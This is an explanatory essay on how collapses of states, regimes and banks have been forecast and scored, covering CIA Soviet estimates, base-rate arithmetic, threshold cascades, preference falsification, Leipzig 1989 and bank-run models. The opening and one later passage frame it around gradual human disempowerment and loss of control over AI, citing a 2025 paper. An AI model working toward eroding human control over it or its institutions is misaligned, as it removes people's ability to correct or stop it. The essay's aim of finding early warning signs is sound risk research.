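# Forecasting sudden institutional collapse, and what its record implies for warning signs of lost human control over AI

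## What a collapse forecast is and how it is scored

A collapse forecast is a judgement of how likely a state, regime or bank is to fail within a stated period. Intelligence agencies write these forecasts for presidents. Political scientists and economists compute them from data, and traders express them in prices. Some researchers think people could lose control of their own institutions to artificial intelligence (AI), and anyone hoping for a warning of that has reason to ask how warnings of earlier collapses turned out.

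Whether the CIA foresaw the Soviet Union's 1991 breakup is disputed. Stansfield Turner, who ran the agency from 1977 to 1981, wrote in 1991 of the "enormity of this failure" to forecast the scale of the Soviet crisis, and The Intercept (2022) repeated his verdict as settled fact. Bruce Berkowitz and Jeffrey Richelson reviewed the declassified estimates and replied in The National Interest's *The CIA Vindicated* (1995) that the agency had warned of the weakening economy throughout the 1980s and later of the coming breakup. Berkowitz's *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse* (2008) rated the same work "generally good and sometimes outstanding". The defenders are not neutral, since Berkowitz began his career at the CIA, and MacEachin, who also defended the agency in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* (1996), had directed its Soviet analysis office for five years. But they quote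 the documents, which the critics mostly did not.

One episode shows how the two verdicts can coexist. On 17 August 1991, just before hardliners moved against Mikhail Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush and his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, went over the CIA's daily brief. Gates counted it as a warning, because the CIA had earlier set out the conditions for a coup and the brief indicated that they now held. Bush recalled that he had no specific information on what might happen or when. The two men differ over what a warning has to contain, though, as Berkowitz points out, they basically agree on the facts.

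### What has to be forecast, and how far ahead

A sudden institutional collapse happens when a state, regime or bank loses, within days to months, its ability to function or command obedience. A bank that shrinks over twenty years does not count, and neither does a government that loses an election and leaves. Fundamentals are the slow-moving conditions that make an institution fragile, such as losses, debt, fading legitimacy or an army of doubtful loyalty. A trigger is the event that makes a fragile institution collapse. An analyst can be right about the fundamentals for fifteen years without being able to say anything useful about the trigger. In the Soviet case, the stalled economy was one of the fundamentals and the August coup was the trigger.

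Berkowitz divides the forecaster's job by time horizon, and each horizon demands a different kind of evidence:

- Long-range warning covers roughly five to ten years. The analyst has to detect the decline and show why political, economic and demographic conditions make recovery difficult. Changes of this kind take about that long, and the period spans several elections, which gives officials time to change strategy and voters time to accept it.
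- Intermediate warning covers one to five years. Here the analyst has to describe plausible routes from decline to crisis, and compare their probabilities as events move. A president can still make large adjustments within a term.
- Immediate warning covers a year or less. The analyst has to name "gates", observable conditions that must be met before the next stage of a collapse can follow, and then report when events have passed through them.

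Forecasts have to be more specific as the event comes closer, and a long-range failure makes later failures more likely, because officials who never noticed the decline will not be looking for the crisis. The scheme also clarifies part of the Soviet dispute. Turner complained about the long-range forecasts and Bush about the last few days, so evidence can settle one complaint without settling the other. Berkowitz concedes that the CIA would have needed first-hand information from the plotters to give Bush what he wanted, which even Gorbachev lacked.

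However, a long-range warning that a country is in deep trouble cannot be proved wrong, because it is compatible with the country's survival. Berkowitz sees this weakness in scholars who had long thought the Soviet system unstable but would not name a time frame, and he treats their views as theory rather than estimates. To be scored, a forecast needs a defined event, a period, and preferably a probability.

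### The scores

Statistical models usually produce a probability of collapse for each country or bank. Someone then picks a cutoff, and every case above it gets a warning. A warning followed by a collapse is a hit, and a warning followed by no collapse is a false alarm. A collapse without a warning is a miss, and a case with neither is a correct all-clear. VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* describes the trade-off forecasters face: a low cutoff catches more of the real cases but raises more false alarms, and a high one does the reverse.

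Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event. Forecasts with longer lead times are usually less accurate. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes a model, built for a CIA-funded task force, that classified about 80% of cases correctly two years ahead and 75% four years ahead.

Precision is the share of warnings that are followed by the event. People often confuse it with the hit rate, which is the share of events that had a warning, but the two can differ widely. Someone who predicts the fall of every government every year has a hit rate of 100% but low precision, because most governments survive any given year.

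The AUC scores a model without requiring a choice of cutoff. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen case that will fail as riskier than a randomly chosen case that will survive. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score depends heavily on which cases are included. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) forecast outbreaks of armed conflict a month ahead and reached an AUC of 0.92 across all countries. The same model reached only 0.79 among countries with no conflict deaths for ten years, where a warning would be new information. Much of the higher score came from the simple pattern that countries just out of a war tend to return to it.

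The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For rare events, even uninformative forecasts get low scores, and the differences between scores are small. If 2% of countries collapse each year, a forecaster who gives every country a 0% chance scores 0.02 and one who gives every country a 2% chance scores 0.0196, though neither has identified which countries are most at risk. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, notes that the Brier score also implicitly puts much of its weight on decision thresholds that hardly matter for extreme events, where it is often worth preparing even at a small probability.

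### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Suppose there are 160 countries, each with a 2% chance of collapse in a given year, and a model correctly classifies 80% of the countries that will collapse and 80% of those that will not. On average, 3.2 countries collapse and the model flags 2.6 of them. It also wrongly flags a fifth of the 156.8 countries that survive, or about 31. So about two or three of its 34 warnings are correct.

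These figures are close to real ones. Goldstone and colleagues counted 160 countries with more than half a million people in 2003, and instability began in 1.9% of the country-years they studied (a country-year is one country observed for one year). They then tested how well an analyst with the model in 1994 would have forecast instability over the next decade by re-estimating the model each year on past data only and flagging the riskiest fifth of countries.

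| | Worked example, one year | Actual test, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 2.6 | 18 |
| False alarms | 31.4 | 233 |
| Misses | 0.6 | 3 |
| Correct all-clears | 125.4 | 992 |
| Precision | 7.5% | 7.2% |

The general formula is short. If b is the base rate (how often the event happens in a comparable group of cases over a given period), h the hit rate and f the share of survivors that the model wrongly flags, then

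precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f).

When b is 2%, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny. For half of the warnings to be correct at the same hit rate, f would have to fall from 20% to about 1.6%.

The same arithmetic can make a model look much better in a study than it will in use. To build their model, Goldstone and colleagues matched each onset of instability with three stable cases, so a quarter of the cases in their sample became unstable. About 60% of the model's warnings were correct in that sample. The difference between that 60% and the 7% comes only from the base rate. "Instability" in their data includes civil wars and the breakdown of democracies as well as the collapse of central authority, so the base rate for collapse alone is lower. If it were 0.5% a year, the imaginary model's precision would drop to 2%.

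Plain accuracy is no help here. Over those ten years an analyst who predicted stability everywhere would have been right 98% of the time, against 81% for the model, and would have missed all 21 onsets. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) puts the point as a problem of design: when crises are rare, an imperfect model can easily lose to the habit of always announcing the common outcome, unless the score reflects how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A stricter cutoff buys some precision. Had the analyst flagged only the riskiest tenth of countries, about 11% of the warnings would have come true, at the price of seven misses instead of three. (The model's later record is worse. Its accuracy fell significantly after 2004, according to the summary *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004*.)

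### When a poor warning is still worth acting on

A warning that is wrong more than nine times in ten can still be useful, depending on what people can do with it. Weather forecasters worked this out long ago with the cost-loss rule, which *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) explains for a general reader. Suppose an event has probability p, a precaution costs C, and the precaution would avoid a loss L. Doing nothing costs pL on average, and taking the precaution costs C, so the precaution is worth taking when p exceeds C/L. If it costs a tenth of the loss, it is worth taking at any probability above 10%.

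Suppose a precaution costs $1 million per country and averts a $100 million loss if a collapse occurs. Among the 160 countries, acting on the 34 warnings costs $34 million and averts about $256 million in losses, a net gain of $222 million. Taking the precaution in all 160 countries gains only $160 million. If the precaution instead costs $10 million per country, acting on the 34 warnings costs about $340 million, more than it saves, so an official would do better to ignore the model.

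Among countries that the model does not flag, the chance of collapse falls from 2% to about 0.5%. The model can therefore change a decision only where C/L lies between 0.5% and 7.5%. Below that range, the precaution is worth taking in every country, and above it, in none. C/L may well fall within the range for contingency plans, extra reporting and a second look at a bank's books, but probably not for an evacuation or a change of alliance.

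Most precautions against political collapse also work only some of the time, so the risk must be higher before acting is worthwhile. Mueller and Rauh assume, for illustration, that an intervention costs $1 billion, that a conflict does $100 billion of damage, and that one intervention in four succeeds. Intervening before a certain war then saves an expected $25 billion, so acting pays once the risk passes about 4%. In their simulation, only 16% of interventions came before an outbreak that would really have happened, and the policy still saved money. When they cut the success rate to one in twenty, the best cutoff rose to nearly 20%. There are hardly any good estimates of what prevention costs or achieves, so the exact cutoffs are less useful than the finding that they depend on how effective intervention is.

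Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use the fable to work out how likely a threat should be before someone raises the alarm. Responding costs six villagers an hour's work at $10 each, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 apiece. The ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is therefore 0.1, and the boy should shout at a 10% chance of a wolf, even though up to nine shouts in ten may then be false. If people respond less as false alarms mount, it can be better to warn less often, and in the simplest version of the model the best threshold for a cheap precaution rises to 58%. For rare events and users who quickly lose patience, however, raising the threshold recovers little of the lost value, because forecasts that confident almost never occur. Roulston and Smith recommend publishing the probability and letting users apply their own cost-loss ratios. That seems right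 for a ministry with its own analysts, but it is less obviously workable for a public that wants to know whether to worry.

### Hindsight and the missing survivors

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once people know what happened. Turner gives an example when he asks why so many people had been "so insensitive to the inevitable". Berkowitz answers that a Soviet collapse was not inevitable in the late 1970s, because harsher rule, as in Belarus and North Korea, could have held the country together for a decade or more, and a more flexible leadership could have brought the Communist Party through reform, as happened in China. MacEachin likewise admits that the CIA never forecast the breakup as inevitable, which is how its critics saw it afterwards. If Berkowitz is right, such a forecast would have been overconfident.

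The bias can also make forecasters look better than they were. A memorandum that lists several possible outcomes, among them a coup, seems prescient once the coup has happened, because readers forget the rest of the list. The usual protection is to write down the event, the date and the probability beforehand and to score every forecast, including the unremarkable ones. But if officials act on a warning and the regime survives because of it, even this method counts the warning as a false alarm.

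Studying only collapses misleads in a similar way. Suppose that nine in ten fallen regimes had stagnant economies. A forecaster can't use that figure without knowing how common stagnation was among regimes that stood. If the share there is also nine in ten, stagnation has no value as a warning sign. Goldstone and colleagues therefore used matched controls. For each African country where instability began in 1969, they drew three others from the region that had stayed stable from 1965 to 1971, and compared all four as they were in 1967. Inflation, public debt, inequality and ethnic diversity were not statistically significant when the researchers added each to the model, although all four appear in well-known explanations of why states break down.

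### Disempowerment without a collapse

All these scores require an event with a date. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that may never have one. Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit and colleagues contrast it with the abrupt takeover that most scenarios of AI risk assume. Loss of control is the broader term for a condition in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems, or the institutions that depend on them, whether it arrives suddenly or slowly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the slow version could become effectively irreversible while the economy appears to thrive. If so, there may be a tipping point, beyond which the change feeds itself and is hard or impossible to reverse, and a society could pass it without any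 notable event to mark the date. No past case provides a base rate for this. The question is whether the methods that foresaw some sudden collapses, and the reasons they missed others, can help people recognise such a point while they can still act.

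## Why collapses come suddenly: thresholds, hidden opinions and runs

Slow decline can end in sudden collapse because deserting a regime or a bank is dangerous or costly when few others do it, and much less so once many have. Each person therefore watches the others or tries to guess what they will do. The models below show how this produces sudden collapses and how much of a collapse a forecaster could predict.

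### A crowd of 100

The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has threshold 0 and will riot alone, another has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins. There are now two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting. This is a threshold cascade, a chain reaction in which each person acts once enough others have acted.

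If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins in and the riot ends there. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, and the number of rioters falls from 100 to 1. Anyone who judged the two crowds by their actions would think one radical and the other law-abiding, though they differ by only one person.

The general rule fits on one line. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) is the share rioting at step t, then

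r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Such a resting point is an equilibrium, a state that nobody has a reason to leave alone.

The original crowd is an extreme case, since it needs exactly one person at each threshold. When Granovetter's colleague Douglas Danforth ran simulations in which people paid more attention to friends than to strangers, the most common result for that crowd was a single rioter. But the jump also appears in a more ordinary population, such as 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the rule above gives about four rioters. At 12.5 it gives nearly everyone, and Granovetter puts the jump at about 12.2. The slightly wider spread puts enough people at the low end to keep the chain going. A poll that tracked only average opinion would not detect this change.

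A large expected turnout can also tempt people to stay at home and let others protest. Political Science Now describes research in Germany by Anselm Hager, Lukas Hensel and colleagues in which supporters of a left-leaning movement became more willing to march as the expected size of their own side grew, while supporters of a right-leaning movement became less willing. So the threshold assumption, that people are more willing to join when they expect more others to, holds for some movements and fails for others, at least where protest is legal and fairly safe.

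### Why nobody sees it coming

Granovetter takes people's preferences as given. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains why those preferences are so hard to see. Social or political pressure leads people to express views in public that they do not hold in private, which is known as preference falsification. In the paper's model, each citizen publicly sides with either the government or the opposition. Siding with the larger camp brings more rewards and fewer punishments, but pretending is uncomfortable, and more so the further the public view is from the private one. As the opposition's expected support rises, the people who dislike the regime most switch first, then those who dislike it a little less.

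Kuran measures how explosive a society is by its "revolutionary potential". This is the size of the shift that a revolution would bring, minus the jump in the opposition's expected support that would be needed to start one. Three of Kuran's imaginary societies show how it works:

| | Little private discontent | More private discontent | More discontent, and better rewards for opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
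| Public opposition now | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expected support needed to start a revolution | No level is enough | Over 50% | Over 20% |
| Public opposition after a revolution | No revolution possible | 80% | 100% |
| Revolutionary potential | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

An observer who counted protesters would rate all three societies as equally calm. In the model, private discontent makes a revolution possible but can't start one by itself, because people who hate a regime still lose by opposing it alone. Kuran cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. Their finding suggests that hardship is a poor basis for forecasting revolt.

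The trigger may be trivial or accidental. In Petrograd on 23 February 1917 (by the old Russian calendar), people were queuing for food because of rumoured shortages, a large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, hundreds of off-duty soldiers were looking for amusement, and women were leaving their factories early to march for Women's Day. The crowds merged, the garrison disintegrated when it met them, and the dynasty fell within four days. Three days before it fell, the British ambassador had reported some disorders, "but nothing serious". Earlier that year, Lenin had predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die before the revolution came.

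A government can also trigger a collapse by easing repression, because this makes joining the opposition less dangerous. Kuran interprets the French Revolution partly in this way, following Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought a bad government was in most danger when it began to reform. A forecaster who treats liberalisation as a sign of stability could therefore mistake a rising risk of collapse for a falling one.

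Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied the theory to Eastern Europe and predicted that revolutions would keep surprising the world. For that paper, the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked East Germans in 1990 whether a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution. About three-quarters said that it had taken them completely by surprise. Kuran defended the prediction in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995) and extended the argument to the Arab uprisings in *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise* (Project Syndicate, 2011).

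### Leipzig, 1989

East Germany offers the best-documented cascade. About 500,000 people joined a revolt there in June 1953. The authorities put it down by force, and mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years. On 4 September 1989, around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling party). From 25 September, Leipzig residents demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, puts peak turnout at more than 300,000 on 6 November. The Berlin Wall fell a few days later, and within a year the state ceased to exist.

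The decisive evening was probably 9 October, when the security forces did not intervene. No group had organised that gathering, according to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995), a book by Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern. Histories usually give the turnout as 70,000. Pravemann and Poppe (2015), in *LEGIDA gezählt*, call that figure an arbitrary construction and report a true range of 124,500 to 166,000. Fitting a threshold model to Leipzig requires both the actual turnout and what people believed it was, and the usual turnout figure for the most important night is too low by a factor of about two.

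Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations, which came in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. Lohmann argues that a demonstration matters because people who see a larger crowd than they expected learn that others have also had bad experiences with the regime. They learn more from seeing ordinary citizens march than known radicals, who would have marched anyway. By the same theory, the demonstrations slowly died out because marching revealed little once everyone knew how bad the regime was.

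A simple threshold model does not predict that decline, because its rioters never leave once they have joined, so the pattern favours Lohmann's version. But the evidence comes from one city in one revolution, and the marchers may have stopped because they had got most of what they wanted, which would produce much the same turnout figures.

Lohmann also gives a small example of how much depends on expectations. Ten people face a regime that falls if at least three revolt. Each values success at 1 and has a private cost of taking part, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. There are three equilibria. In the first, nobody revolts and the regime survives. In the second, each person revolts with a probability of 3.6%, and the regime has about a 0.5% chance of falling. In the third, those figures are 28% and about 57%. The people and their grievances are the same in all three.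 *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) has a related model in which a vanguard uses violence to persuade the public that discontent is widespread. In one equilibrium revolution is possible, and structural conditions affect how many people are expected to mobilise. In another, revolution certainly will not happen. If the world is like this, data on poverty or inequality may predict revolt poorly even when both matter.

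### Can hidden opinions explain anything?

An explanation based on hidden opinions is hard to refute. Researchers can attribute a regime's fall to secret hatred, and its survival to either the absence of that hatred or a fear of going first. The legal scholar Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, lists the French Revolution, the Arab Spring and the elections of both Barack Obama and Donald Trump among the events that hidden preferences made hard to anticipate. A theory applied to such varied events should also specify which outcomes would contradict it.

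Evidence gathered after the event helps little. For Iran, Kuran relies partly on what people said once the Shah had gone, and concedes in a note that those who served a fallen regime have a strong incentive to say they did so out of fear. Opp, Voss and Gern surveyed 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990 and found that many believed their own protest had made a difference. Opp takes such answers as evidence that protesters overestimated their influence. Lohmann objects that the respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded, and doubts that they would have answered the same way had it failed. Opp replies that surveys still reveal more about real attitudes than a formal model with no data. Both criticisms seem fair, so there is no reliable record of what people thought about their chances in September 1989.

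Kuran answered the charge by arguing that private preferences can be measured, and that hardly anyone had collected the data because no theory had required them. The Allensbach Institute was already working on ways to detect changes in private opinion and the pressures that separate it from public opinion. Kuran thought it might soon be possible to track a society's revolutionary potential, but warned that announcing a high potential might set off the revolution or lead the government to prevent it.

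East Germany had collected some of this information. Its Central Institute for Youth Research ran written polls, usually with more than 1,000 respondents. People filled them out in groups so that their answers stayed anonymous. Lohmann notes that the polls fell short of Western standards for a representative sample, though the institute chose people at random within large factories and school districts. Polls like these make Kuran's theory testable. If people said anonymously that they were content and then deserted the regime in large numbers a few months later, that would count against the theory.

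The polls do not measure people's thresholds. A person may know that they dislike the government without knowing how large a protest would have to be before they joined it. Researchers can assume values for these thresholds in computer simulations, and *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses such simulations to study why cascades are possible but rare. The results show that Kuran's mechanism is internally consistent, but they cannot show how close a particular country is to a cascade.

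So the reply works for private discontent, which pollsters can sometimes measure in advance, but mostly fails for the point at which people act on it.

### A run on a sound bank

The economist Thomas Schelling developed a model much like Granovetter's at about the same time. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, he listed both bank runs and revolutions among its applications. Bank runs are easier to model because the payoffs are sums of money.

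Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of bank runs in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), and Diamond later gave a numerical example in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007). In the example, 100 depositors each put in 1. Each unit of the bank's assets is worth 1 if sold early and 2 if held to the end. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows beforehand which ones. The bank promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. This insures depositors against an urgent need for money, because those who have one get more than the 1 their assets would fetch, while those who can wait accept a little less than 2.

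If only those 25 withdraw, the bank sells 32 units of assets to pay them. The other 68 grow to 136, and each of the 75 who waited gets about 1.81. In general, if n people withdraw early, each of the others gets

2 × (100 − 1.28n) / (100 − n),

until the money runs out.

| Early withdrawals | Paid later to each depositor who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 1.63 |
| 56 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 1.26 |
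| 70 | 0.69 |
| 78 | 0.01 |

Waiting pays better than the 1.28 on offer as long as no more than about 56 people withdraw. Past that point everyone does better by withdrawing, and after 78 withdrawals the bank is empty, with 22 people still in the queue. Each depositor should therefore do what they expect the others to do, whether that is waiting or running, and either expectation comes true if everyone shares it.

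The bank in this example has made no bad loans, though only the historical record can show whether real runs often hit sound banks. Deposit insurance removes the danger of a run, because insured depositors have no reason to care what the others do. A rule that the bank stops paying after 25 withdrawals also removes it, provided the bank knows in advance how many people will really need cash.

The model is nearly useless for forecasting, though, because it has two possible outcomes and doesn't determine which will occur. Anything that leads depositors to expect a run can start one, even a rumour they know is false, if they think others believe it.

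### How weak fundamentals can decide the outcome

Part of the difficulty comes from the basic model's unrealistic assumption that everyone knows exactly how strong the bank is, and knows that everyone else knows it too. In a "global game", each person instead gets slightly different private information about the institution's strength. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used this idea to study currency attacks in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998), and found that small differences in information could leave only one outcome for each level of strength.

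In a simplified version, a regime falls if the share of citizens who protest exceeds its strength, θ. Each protester gains 1 if the regime falls and loses c whether or not it falls. If everyone knows that θ is 0.4, everyone protesting and no one protesting are both equilibria.

When citizens have private readings of the regime's strength, some see signs so bad that they expect it to fall even if hardly anyone protests, so they protest whatever the rest do. Citizens with slightly higher readings can work this out, so they expect some turnout and protest too, and the same reasoning extends to people with higher readings still. Meanwhile, people who think the regime could survive even if everyone marched stay at home, which discourages those with slightly lower readings. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff between protesting and staying at home.

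To find it, consider a citizen whose reading lies exactly at the cutoff. If people have no other information to go on, this citizen cannot tell whether most others have seen better signs or worse ones, so every turnout from 0 to 100% looks equally likely. The chance that turnout exceeds θ is then 1 − θ, and the citizen is undecided when that chance equals the cost. The regime therefore falls whenever

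θ < 1 − c.

When c is 0.7, the regime falls if a protest by fewer than 30% of citizens could bring it down, and otherwise it survives.

Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner applied this reasoning to the Diamond–Dybvig bank in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs* (2005). The mathematics is harder there, because once the bank is certain to run out of money, each additional withdrawal makes joining the run less attractive. They still found a single cutoff in fundamentals, below which depositors run. When fundamentals are very poor, depositors withdraw whatever they expect others to do. Between that point and the cutoff, they run even though everyone would do better if everyone waited. Such a run is a panic, but weak fundamentals determine whether it happens. Goldstein and Pauzner also calculated the probability of a run and found that it rises when a bank promises more to depositors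 who withdraw early.

The single cutoff gives a forecaster something to measure, but it exists only if people's private information is precise enough compared with what everyone knows in common. A televised march or an official statement reaches everybody at once, and each person knows that the others have seen it too. If such public news is precise enough, it can make both outcomes possible again, and it is most abundant in the middle of a crisis.

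### Fragility and timing

Even someone with perfect knowledge of the fundamentals could not predict the date of a collapse, as Granovetter's model of crowds illustrates. Suppose that thresholds for joining a riot are spread evenly from 0 to 99% in a large city, and that each crowd is a random draw of 100 residents. In 37% of crowds, nobody is willing to start. In another 14%, one person starts and nobody is ready to follow, so about half of all crowds produce at most one rioter. Some of the others produce much larger riots, even though every crowd is drawn from the same population.

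Suppose instead that each incident in a city has a 10% chance of growing into a large riot. Granovetter calculates a 35% chance that ten incidents pass without one. On average the first large riot comes with the tenth incident, but there is a 10% chance that it comes with the first and a 12% chance that it hasn't come after twenty. An analyst who knew the exact figure could rank this city as far more dangerous than one with a 1% chance per incident, and could use the usual number of incidents to give a fair probability of a large riot in the coming year, but could not tell which incident would start it.

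## The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia: what analysts and scholars foresaw

US analysts of the Soviet Union were in a similar position for about fifteen years. They could see the danger growing but could not tell which crisis would be the last. Their record is fairly easy to check, because the government has released many of their papers from the time. Benjamin Fischer, who worked for the CIA's History Staff, reprinted the originals from the final years in *US Intelligence on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, 1989-1991*. His *At Cold War's End* (1999) goes through them in order and compares them with events.

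Some of the papers are National Intelligence Estimates, in which the US intelligence agencies set out a view they have agreed on line by line, with any dissents attached. The others came from the CIA's Office of Soviet Analysis alone and were often gloomier.

### An ailing economy and a secure regime

In July 1977, fourteen years before the Soviet Union collapsed, the CIA issued *Soviet Economic Problems and Prospects*. The Soviet economy had grown for a generation by using more labour and capital each year, and the CIA's economists expected this method to yield much less growth over the next decade. They thought the slowdown could set off an intense debate in Moscow about military spending, at about the time that new leaders took over. All of this happened, but the paper did not forecast a collapse, so it has no predicted date to check. The economic problems it described could also have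 led to decades of stagnation.

As head of the CIA, Turner gave Congress much the same assessment every year from 1977 to 1980, and MacEachin reprints excerpts. In September 1980 Turner testified that Soviet leaders could "muddle down" for a while but not indefinitely, and that by the mid-1980s things might look so dismal that they would turn to structural reform. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and tried structural reform. This forecast had the best timing of the long-range ones, though Turner said only that it might happen.

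The National Intelligence Estimate of November 1985 was more specific, and its main political judgement was wrong. The agencies described an economy that had been slowing since the 1950s and a society with many ills. But they judged that over the next five years, "and for the foreseeable future", these troubles would neither challenge the Kremlin's political control nor threaten the economy with collapse. Berkowitz defends the estimate on the ground that five years is the normal horizon and the collapse came just beyond it. The five years did end in November 1990, and the Soviet Union lasted until December 1991, but the challenge to political control came sooner. Voters defeated many Communist candidates in March 1989. In March 1990 Lithuania declared independence, and the Communist Party lost its constitutional monopoly of power. The judgement had therefore failed eight months before the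 five years ended, and the agencies had also extended it beyond five years by adding "for the foreseeable future".

The agencies also wrote that they could not rule out a serious threat to the regime at some unforeseeable time, a statement that no outcome could have contradicted.

The analysts misjudged the politics. In a December 1982 paper, the CIA had expected the police and the population's habit of putting up with hardship to contain any discontent the economy produced. Gorbachev then loosened the controls himself. MacEachin answers the critics by arguing that many of the decisive events followed from choices that even Gorbachev could not have predicted in 1985. That seems right, and it also means that nobody should have been confident about the foreseeable future. By July 1987 CIA analysts had come closer, writing that the party might abruptly reverse course and discard Gorbachev if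 it suspected that the process was getting out of control. Hardliners tried to do that four years later.

### Two forecasts in the autumn of 1989

In September 1989 a CIA analyst, Grey Hodnett, warned the administration of George H. W. Bush that Gorbachev might fail. Hodnett's paper, *Gorbachev's Domestic Gambles and Instability in the USSR*, was one of the first to give the administration this warning. Gorbachev was betting that dialogue and some concessions would satisfy the non-Russian republics, that he could put off raising prices until he had the budget under control, and that elected councils could take over the work of governing from the Communist Party. Hodnett thought these bets rested on "questionable premises and wishful thinking", and argued that people who were free to protest but could not get what they wanted would protest more. Frozen prices encouraged hoarding and increased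 subsidies, when the budget deficit had already grown from an average of 16.7 billion roubles a year in 1981–85 to a projected 126 billion. The party was also losing its power to give orders before anything else could hold the country together.

Judging by the chronology in Fischer, several of the paper's short-range forecasts were very good. Hodnett thought that Lithuania's Communist Party might declare itself independent of Moscow, which it did three months later. Hodnett also gave high odds that unrest would create strong pressure for a much harder crackdown, perhaps within six months. Soviet troops entered Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, four months after the paper. Hodnett named the Baltic region as the most likely place for a crackdown, and in January 1991 Soviet forces killed demonstrators in Lithuania and Latvia. Hodnett also noted that the economic and security interests tying some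 republics to the union might not restrain Ukrainians.

The longer-term forecast underestimated how quickly the collapse would come. If economic reform failed, Hodnett expected instability to rise over the near to medium term and then remain high, probably leading to revolution, a hard-right takeover, or "Ottomanization", a long imperial decline in which the republics broke off piece by piece. The Soviet Union ceased to exist 27 months later. The forecast was not exactly wrong, since it included revolution, but a reader would have expected more time.

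The same paper warns that the fear and anger of the Soviet elite "could still crystalize in an attempted coup". In Fischer's collection, this warning is part of Hodnett's September assessment, although Berkowitz quotes it as part of a National Intelligence Estimate from the spring of 1989. The correction shortens the lead time only slightly, to 23 months, but it matters for the dispute over the record because the CIA's Soviet office gave the warning and the other agencies had not signed it.

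The analysts were calmer in the National Intelligence Estimate they wrote together two months later, in November 1989. The estimate looked two years ahead and judged Gorbachev's position relatively secure. Most analysts expected the turmoil to be manageable without repression severe enough to derail reform, and thought concessions and warnings would probably blunt the Baltic drive for secession. They correctly foresaw that the coming local elections would weaken the party and produce something like a multiparty system in some republics. But Lithuania declared independence within four months, and the coup against Gorbachev came after 21 months.

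John Helgerson, the CIA's Deputy Director for Intelligence, dissented in the estimate itself. He argued that even if Gorbachev stayed in power and avoided repression, there was a significant chance that he would "progressively lose control of events" within the two years the estimate covered. Helgerson thought neither the old political system nor the new one could cope with the demands that reform had released. His dissent was the decade's best forecast of what would happen within a president's term, but anyone who read only the agreed text would have missed it.

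According to Gates, who worked in the White House, the pessimistic assessments led to a secret contingency group under Condoleezza Rice, which studied what a Soviet collapse would mean for the United States.

### Scenarios, gates and a deadline

In November 1990 the agencies tried again, forecasting one year ahead. They wrote that they were less certain about the Soviet future than at any time in their forty years of writing estimates on the country. They described four scenarios and, unusually, gave odds.

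| Scenario | Odds given | What happened over the next year or so |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration short of anarchy | Close to even | A fair description of the first nine months |
| Anarchy, with the breakdown of the economy and of central authority | About 1 in 5 or less | Central authority broke down after August 1991, without general civil war or famine |
| Military intervention | About 1 in 5 or less | Killings in the Baltic republics in January 1991, and a failed coup in August |
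| "Light at the end of the tunnel" | About 1 in 5 or less | No |

These odds are hard to evaluate. The agencies warned that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive and that one could lead to another, and roughly three of them occurred in turn. A 20% forecast that comes true gets a poor Brier score of 0.64, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get that score on one in five of their 20% forecasts, and a single case isn't enough to judge calibration.

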